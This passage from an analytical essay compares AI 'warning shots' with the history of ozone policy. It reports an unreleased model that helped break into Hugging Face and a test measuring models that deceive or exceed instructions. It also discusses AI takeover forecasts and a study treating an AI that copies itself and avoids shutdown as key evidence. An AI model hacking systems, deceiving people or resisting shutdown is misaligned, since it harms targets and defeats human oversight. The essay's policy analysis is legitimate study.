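The July incidents led the organisations involved to change their practices. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part, according to Fortune (2026). In August it held back some work on GPT-6 Astra, which Axios judged to be perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI stopped its riskiest tests and had resumed most of them by October, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

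*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed, on 28 September, that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This is good evidence that testing can change a decision before any harm occurs. But OpenAI set the bar and judged the result itself, a weakness shared by DuPont's 1975 promise. The delay was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

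Calls for government action came in the same months. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. AISI discovered its own incident that same day, so the test cannot have prompted the letter, though the Hugging Face break-in might have. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the resulting plan was still only a proposal in early December. It is too soon to treat that as evidence that warning shots don't work, because in October 1985, five months after the Halley paper, no newspaper had yet printed a map of the ozone hole.

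Sceptics have better arguments than the lack of quick results. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. It also expects AI disasters to increase demand for AI, because defenders will want it too. The Hugging Face case fits that prediction, since the company said it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own. CFCs had no such effect, because nobody thought that using more of them would protect the ozone layer. The essay concludes that governments should not wait for a warning shot that produces an adequate response, because one may never come.

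*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the related point that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. The ozone history supports this. By 1985 scientists had spent 11 years explaining how CFCs could thin the ozone layer, so when Farman's team reported a loss, CFCs were already a suspected cause.

*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about the attention an incident brings, since advocates can then ask for a response to a demonstrated failure instead of a predicted one. But it warns that people may draw the wrong lesson. For example, the spray-can bans of 1978 left the public thinking that the ozone problem was solved.

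*Warning shots: a theory*, written in August 2026, disputes the premise that governments need a catastrophe before they will act. It argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster because it would kill other people, but an AI disaster could kill them too. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before any had exploded. That example also shows that understanding a danger isn't always enough, because, as the essay concedes, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. A reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and that only something visceral will change them.

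The American spray-can ban is some evidence for the essay's view, since the government acted on a calculation alone. But the ban was the easier step, and governments agreed to end CFC production altogether only after scientists had explained the ozone hole.

### Thirteen years, or three

The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the Antarctic ozone layer may not recover until about 2066. Some forecasts for AI leave much less time. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The table shows how far ozone policy had progressed three years after each of its main warnings.

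| Warning | Three years later |
|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | No national ban, even on spray cans |
| Halley paper, May 1985 | Treaty signed but not yet in force |
| Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988 | CFC production frozen in member countries and a full phase-out agreed, but no cut yet required |

If the worst of the ozone loss had occurred within three years of any of these warnings, it would have come before the treaty required anyone to cut CFC production below 1986 levels.

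The problem also grew slowly while the diplomats talked. Between the Halley paper and the signing of the treaty, 28 months passed. At the 5% yearly growth of the early 1980s, CFC production would have risen by about 12% in that time. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls to a third each year. Over 28 months that is a factor of

3^(28/12) ≈ 13

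so a training run that only the largest companies could afford when talks began might be within reach of many others by the time they ended.

Ozone has a less clear advantage in reversibility. No one can recall CFC-12 once it is in the air, and the average molecule stays there for a century, whereas OpenAI could switch off the unreleased model that helped to break into Hugging Face. AI is easier to reverse as long as a developer holds the only copies of the model. That option disappears once other people have downloaded it, and a takeover of the kind Christiano fears would by definition remove people's power to undo it. Grey and Segerie point out more generally that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that humanity does not survive. Every government survived the ozone hole and could still tighten the treaty in London.

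Responses to AI can also be faster, which is one answer to the argument from speed. Unlike a refrigerator maker phasing out CFCs, an AI company can stop a training run without rebuilding a factory, and OpenAI's two-week pause needed no treaty. But an agreement among rivals is much harder to achieve than a pause by one company, and there is no obvious reason to expect diplomacy to move faster because the technology does.

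The three-year forecast may also be wrong. Industrial countries ended most CFC production about 22 years after the first warning. If the greatest danger from AI is two decades away, a response at that pace might almost be fast enough.

### A danger that people still dispute

By 1985, October ozone over Halley had fallen by about 90 Dobson units, and anyone who doubted the record could check it against satellite data. There is no comparable measurement of the danger from AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that expertise counts for little in forecasting that danger. It suggests that people should trust a physician over an eight-year-old to read a scan, but perhaps not to predict an apocalypse, because no one can really know whether forecasts that look more than a decade ahead and rest on several assumptions are right. It argues for addressing AI's nearer harms instead.

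This goes too far as a general rule, because Molina and Rowland's forecast covered many decades and rested on several assumptions. Other chemists could check it because they could measure each step, a reaction or an absorption, in a laboratory. Estimates of the ozone loss kept changing, but they were all estimates of the same quantity. Researchers can test parts of the argument about AI in a similar way by measuring how often a model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, as AISI did. But they have no agreed way to calculate the probability of a takeover from those results.

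People disagree very widely about AI risk. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people on different sides of this disagreement. The finding that would have mattered most to them was an evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. It would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the probability of doom from 0.1% to 1%.

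By Bayes' rule, they therefore considered such a finding about ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Someone who started at 10% and gave the evidence the same weight would reach 53%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same warning, but only the second would now think catastrophe more likely than not. To reach 50%, the sceptic would need evidence about a thousand times more likely if the danger is real. One researcher, asked what would be convincing enough, said that an AI would have to take control of a data centre, which the essay argues would probably be too late.
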